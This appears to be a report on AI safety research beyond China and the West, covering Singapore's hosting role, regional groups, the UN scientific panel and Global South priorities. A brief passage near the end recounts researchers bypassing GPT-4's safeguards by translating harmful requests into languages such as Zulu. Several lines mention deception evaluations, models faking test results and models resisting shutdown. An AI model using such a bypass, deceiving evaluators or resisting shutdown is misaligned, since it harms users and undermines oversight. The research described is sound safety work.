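Paul Triolo, an adviser on US-China relations, called the dispute a "potential watershed moment" in Briefly's extracts from the WIRED article. Triolo thinks the United States benefits when Chinese researchers come to NeurIPS, but notes that some American officials want the two countries' scientists to work apart. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney thinks a split is already visible. Zhang analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration on AI between the two countries peaked in 2019, with one cluster of research forming around China and another around the United States.

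Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, goes further and sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. That is too strong, since 141 NeurIPS papers had authors in both. The growth of Chinese computer science can also lower the share of joint work. Authors based in China wrote 40 per cent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, published in 2025.

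The organised meetings on AI safety continued during the dispute. The London dialogue took place within weeks of the boycott call, the second Singapore conference followed in May, and Western scientists spoke in Shanghai in July. CAST's measures had little effect on someone like Yao, whose reputation does not depend on another conference paper. They matter far more to a young researcher who needs a recognised publication and funding to travel to Sydney. Separation is therefore likely to appear first among younger researchers, while their professors continue to meet.

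## AI safety researchers outside China and the West

The joint statements, papers and meetings described so far mostly link China with North America and Europe. People in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India, Africa and Latin America also work on AI safety, but few appear in the best-known joint texts. Of the roughly 115 people named in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, five worked at institutions in Japan, South Korea or India, and none in Latin America. Four of the five came from government bodies: two from South Korea's AI safety institute, one from Japan's and one from India's IT ministry. The fifth was Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. About 30 came from Singapore, more than from China.

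### Singapore as host

Wancore's *Singapore’s Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide* reproduces an article in which Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped convene the first Singapore conference, said that the country "gets along well with both East and West". He added that Singapore does not expect to build human-level AI itself, so it gains if the countries that might build it talk to each other. The organisers, like the guests, came from both sides. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, ran the second conference with support from Tegmark's American Future of Life Institute and Beijing-based Concordia AI.

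Singapore also has commercial reasons for hosting. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) admitted that the country could not outspend the biggest AI powers and said it would compete on trust instead. She hoped companies and researchers would prefer a place where AI was well governed. At least one safety group has set up there. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* announces that the American non-profit, which helped start the IDAIS meetings, will run its Asian work from the new office.

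Hosting has given Singapore a limited say over the text. Its people held three of the 14 seats on the 2026 steering committee and two of the seven writing posts, but none of the three lead writers was from Singapore. IMDA staff also filled four of the seven places in the secretariat.

It is harder to tell whether Singapore's own concerns shaped the Consensus's priorities. Teo named four: fakes and scams that destroy trust, cyberattacks, lost jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies whose systems nobody in Singapore can fully inspect. Teo mentioned loss of control only as a further danger that experts were raising. The Consensus covers cyberattacks at length, but jobs and dependence mostly fall outside the scope of a list of technical research problems.

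The choice of subjects is better evidence of Singapore's influence. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and that July the contributors devoted a companion report to managing agents. They also argued that doubts about reliability and security were holding back adoption, so safety research would help innovation. Teo had made the same argument when she opened the conference, but AI companies make it too, and several had employees at the conference.

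### Who works on safety in Singapore

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened in early 2025 as a shared office and meeting place. It started to become an international research organisation that December, and by autumn 2026 it had grown from 1.2 full-time-equivalent staff to 10, according to its job advertisement *Head of Operations* (2026). It planned to double its staff again within months.

SASH has built a portable device to demonstrate inference verification, which means checking what an AI system's computers are running. The IDAIS signatories in Venice had asked for this kind of research. SASH has also published work with the governments of Singapore and South Korea on cyber risks and AI agents.

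Neo Research, an evaluator growing out of SASH, tests models for deception and for risks from agents. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk by its founder, Clement Neo, mentions a recent evaluation of DeepSeek v4 Pro. SASH describes its work as the first comprehensive, independent safety evaluation of a frontier Chinese model. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as comprehensive, since Concordia AI had been scoring DeepSeek's models since 2025.

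SASH is based in Singapore, but many of its ties are to people and groups from elsewhere. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, lives mainly in London and used to work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. According to the invitation to SASH's launch party, the first members to present their work came from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society. None of those groups began in Asia. SASH therefore seems to be more a new meeting point for people who already worked on relations between China and the West than a Southeast Asian school of AI safety.

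A meeting point is still useful, especially to younger researchers who can no longer count on seeing each other at NeurIPS. SASH ran a residential fellowship from 21 September to 4 December 2026, with mentors from Tsinghua, Fudan, Oxford, the National University of Singapore, Concordia AI and FAR.AI. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* offered fellows S$5,000 a month, housing, and up to US$30,000 of computing per project.

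The government's own Singapore AI Safety Institute has done more work specific to the region. It draws on a research centre at Nanyang Technological University with a S$50 million state grant, according to its *About Us* page. Its website includes *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and a joint test with South Korea of whether AI agents leak private data during routine office work. The institute also reports on a challenge in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. The applications behaved inconsistently, and their protections were inadequate across languages.

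### Japan, India, Africa and Latin America

Most independent groups outside China and the West were founded recently, and much of their work is training newcomers. Japan's AI Alignment Network, a non-profit founded in 2023, brings together alignment researchers and helped organise a technical safety conference in Tokyo in 2024. In South Korea, the government's AI safety institute seems to be the main partner for foreigners.

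The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras works on fairness, explainability and the safe use of AI in India. Google gave it initial funding. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, advised on the first International AI Safety Report as India's nominee and now sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The centre's work fits ETO's broad definition of safety much better than Concordia's narrow one.

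The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and publishes mainly on law and policy for very capable AI. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, offers courses and office space. Benjamin Sturgeon, who helped start it, published HumanAgencyBench in 2025, a test of whether AI assistants leave important decisions to their users. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub runs courses and reading groups for students in Argentina. These groups study some of the same questions as researchers in London or Shanghai, and several use the same reading lists. However, none of them produces nearly as much research as a single large group at Tsinghua or Fudan.

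Counting only groups that call themselves safety groups is especially misleading for Africa. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, for example, works on AI for African languages. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in isiZulu because it was trained on too little isiZulu text, fixing it is safety research by ETO's definition, even if Marivate's colleagues call it something else.

### Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's network

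In 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net. It belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations linked to China's Belt and Road programme. The network's aims include using AI for sustainable development, addressing AI safety and risk, helping countries build their own capacity, and sharing the benefits of AI.

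AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 39 members. Of these, 27 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, and one works in each of Brazil, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The list connects three more people with Brazil, Kenya and Türkiye, and describes two of them as "originally" from those countries. Many of the Chinese members are known from other projects, including Xue Lan, Yang Yaodong of the alignment survey and Wei Kai of CAICT. Xie Minxi works at Concordia AI, whose Chinese name is Anyuan AI.

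The network's first output was a joint statement on researchers' responsibilities to the world: to explore several approaches to AI, warn of ethical risks early, turn research into policy proposals, and listen to the public as well as inform it. This fits Haas's picture of experts who connect science with policy. But the statement contains no red lines, thresholds or research projects. People could sign it whether they think human extinction from AI is absurd or likely, so membership is weak evidence of a person's causal beliefs.

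### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider membership. It has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years from February 2026. According to the United Nations, they came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and the selection took account of geography, gender and discipline as well as expertise. The table compares the panel with the other two groups:

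| Group | People | China | The West | Singapore | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | About 115 | 21 | About 55 | About 30 | About 10 |
| AIR Net | 39 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| UN panel | 40 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 21 |

The first two rows group people by institution, but the UN lists its panel members by country, which makes the panel look more geographically diverse than it is. At least five of the 21 people in the last column work at universities in North America or Europe. For example, Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, is a professor at Princeton. If those five were counted by institution, 40 per cent of the panel would still come from outside China, the West and Singapore, compared with less than 10 per cent of each of the other two groups.

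Before the UN's AI panel was created, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that his side wanted governments to have more say in nominations and some guidance over the panel's work. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries' position is understandable if few of their scientists have other ways to join such bodies, but adopting it would have made the members' independence harder to defend.

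The General Assembly approved the members of the artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The American delegate called the panel an overreach, and the Chinese delegate asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel despite their country's opposition.

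The UN AI scientific panel has a small but important overlap with the AI safety network. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Ravindran had advised on the first edition, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore contributed to the Consensus. newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026) identifies the Chinese members as Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert. Neither is among the six people from Chinese institutions who signed most of the early IDAIS statements.

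### Does wider membership change which risks come first?

The panel's first work, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its summary begins the discussion of risk with harms that people already suffer: sexual abuse imagery, chatbots that reinforce delusions, misleading content and cyberattacks. It then warns of catastrophic outcomes and adds that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

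The panel gives the "AI divide" much more room than the International AI Safety Report does, whose 2026 edition dropped the topic. In the panel's view, a country can have access to AI and still have no influence over how companies build it. About 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent.

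Machine translation into or from Tigrinya has translated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as "intravenous insecticides". Tigrinya is spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

So the wider group added risks and reordered them, but kept the ones that worry Bengio. Its membership may not be the cause, because the General Assembly asked for an assessment of opportunities and impacts as well as risks. A panel drawn entirely from California might also have written about inequality if given the same instructions. The General Assembly also excluded military AI from the panel's remit. The panel's examples of its next planned briefs include the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work, but not loss of control.

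The panel's agreement with safety researchers about extreme risks is also weaker evidence than it looks. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report on alignment failures and on the difficulty of acting before the evidence is complete, and Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. Mila, his institute in Montreal, says that several of its people helped to produce the UN report. The panel's members promise only broad agreement, so the text doesn't show what any individual member, such as the one from Burkina Faso, thinks about models that resist being shut down.

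Some critics doubt that the panel is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that it has not explained how it secures its independence or shown that it has done so. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Similar donors also funded much of the early AI safety movement, so shared funding is another possible explanation for shared beliefs, one that regional balance does not rule out.

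### The complaint about priorities

Several scholars from Africa, India and Latin America think the international debate about AI starts from the wrong assumptions. Rachel Adams, a South African researcher, argued in her 2024 book *The New Empire of AI* that AI is deepening inequality between rich and poor countries. Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico wrote in 2022 that AI already does large-scale violence to people in what she calls the majority world. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, then at Google, showed that American methods for making AI fair rely on assumptions that often fail in India, such as the assumption that data represents the people affected.

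The complaint is that money and attention are limited, and that people who have never lived with the nearer harms decide how to divide them. People can make this complaint and still accept that AI could escape human control. A conference on deceptive models does not help a nurse in Asmara whose translation program has put insecticide in a prescription. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told UN News (2026) that where skills and institutions are missing, AI can leave communities dependent on systems that others built "without them in mind".

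Governments also tend to put access and capacity-building ahead of safety. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, which 91 countries and organisations endorsed, has seven themes. One is trustworthy AI, while most of the others concern access, skills, science and growth, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on consultations before the Geneva meeting that drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Because this result compares governments with other groups rather than North with South, it can't show what African or Indian researchers would have chosen.

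Safety researchers from the same regions have answered this, including Cecil Abungu of ILINA and colleagues in their 2024 paper *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The argument is strongest for countries with little protection. If a new model lets criminals attack hospitals or banks, a country with few security engineers will suffer more than one with thousands, even though it had no part in building the model. The UN panel agrees that the Global South is more exposed to misuse for this reason.

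Immediate and extreme harms from AI sometimes have the same cause. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages that were scarce in their training data. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. This weakness leaves Zulu speakers less protected and can be exploited by attackers in any country, so one set of tests could help with both problems. Researchers concerned with either kind of harm should find this work easy to support.

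Studying whether a model fakes its test results takes specialists and computers that could otherwise be used for medical translation. The choice between them depends partly on how much influence local researchers have over foreign AI companies. If researchers in Nairobi can change what companies in San Francisco do, working on frontier models could protect a great many Kenyans. Otherwise, they may do more good by helping Kenyan banks and hospitals withstand the effects of AI developed elsewhere. Josephine Teo hopes that small countries can shape international standards together, which assumes they can have this kind of influence. There is little evidence so far either way.

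### Who works with whom

The clearest ties between these regions are among government institutes. Besides the joint test by Singapore and South Korea, testers from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya worked with Western counterparts in 2025 to examine models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu.

Independent groups more often have a partner in the West. Abungu's co-authors included Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Canadian think tank that published their paper. Sturgeon's included a researcher in the United States. The partners SASH names in its advertisement are FAR.AI, Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum, the Future of Life Institute and an Oxford group. None is from India, Africa or Latin America, though the advertisement may not list every partner.

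One would expect this pattern when money, well-known co-authors and the leading AI companies are in a few rich countries. Groups in Cape Town and Buenos Aires may each know people in London and California but not each other. They then depend on those people for introductions, much as many Western researchers depend on Concordia for introductions in China. The UN panel may reduce this dependence a little, because its eight members from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean will draft reports with colleagues from India, Pakistan, the Philippines and China until February 2029.
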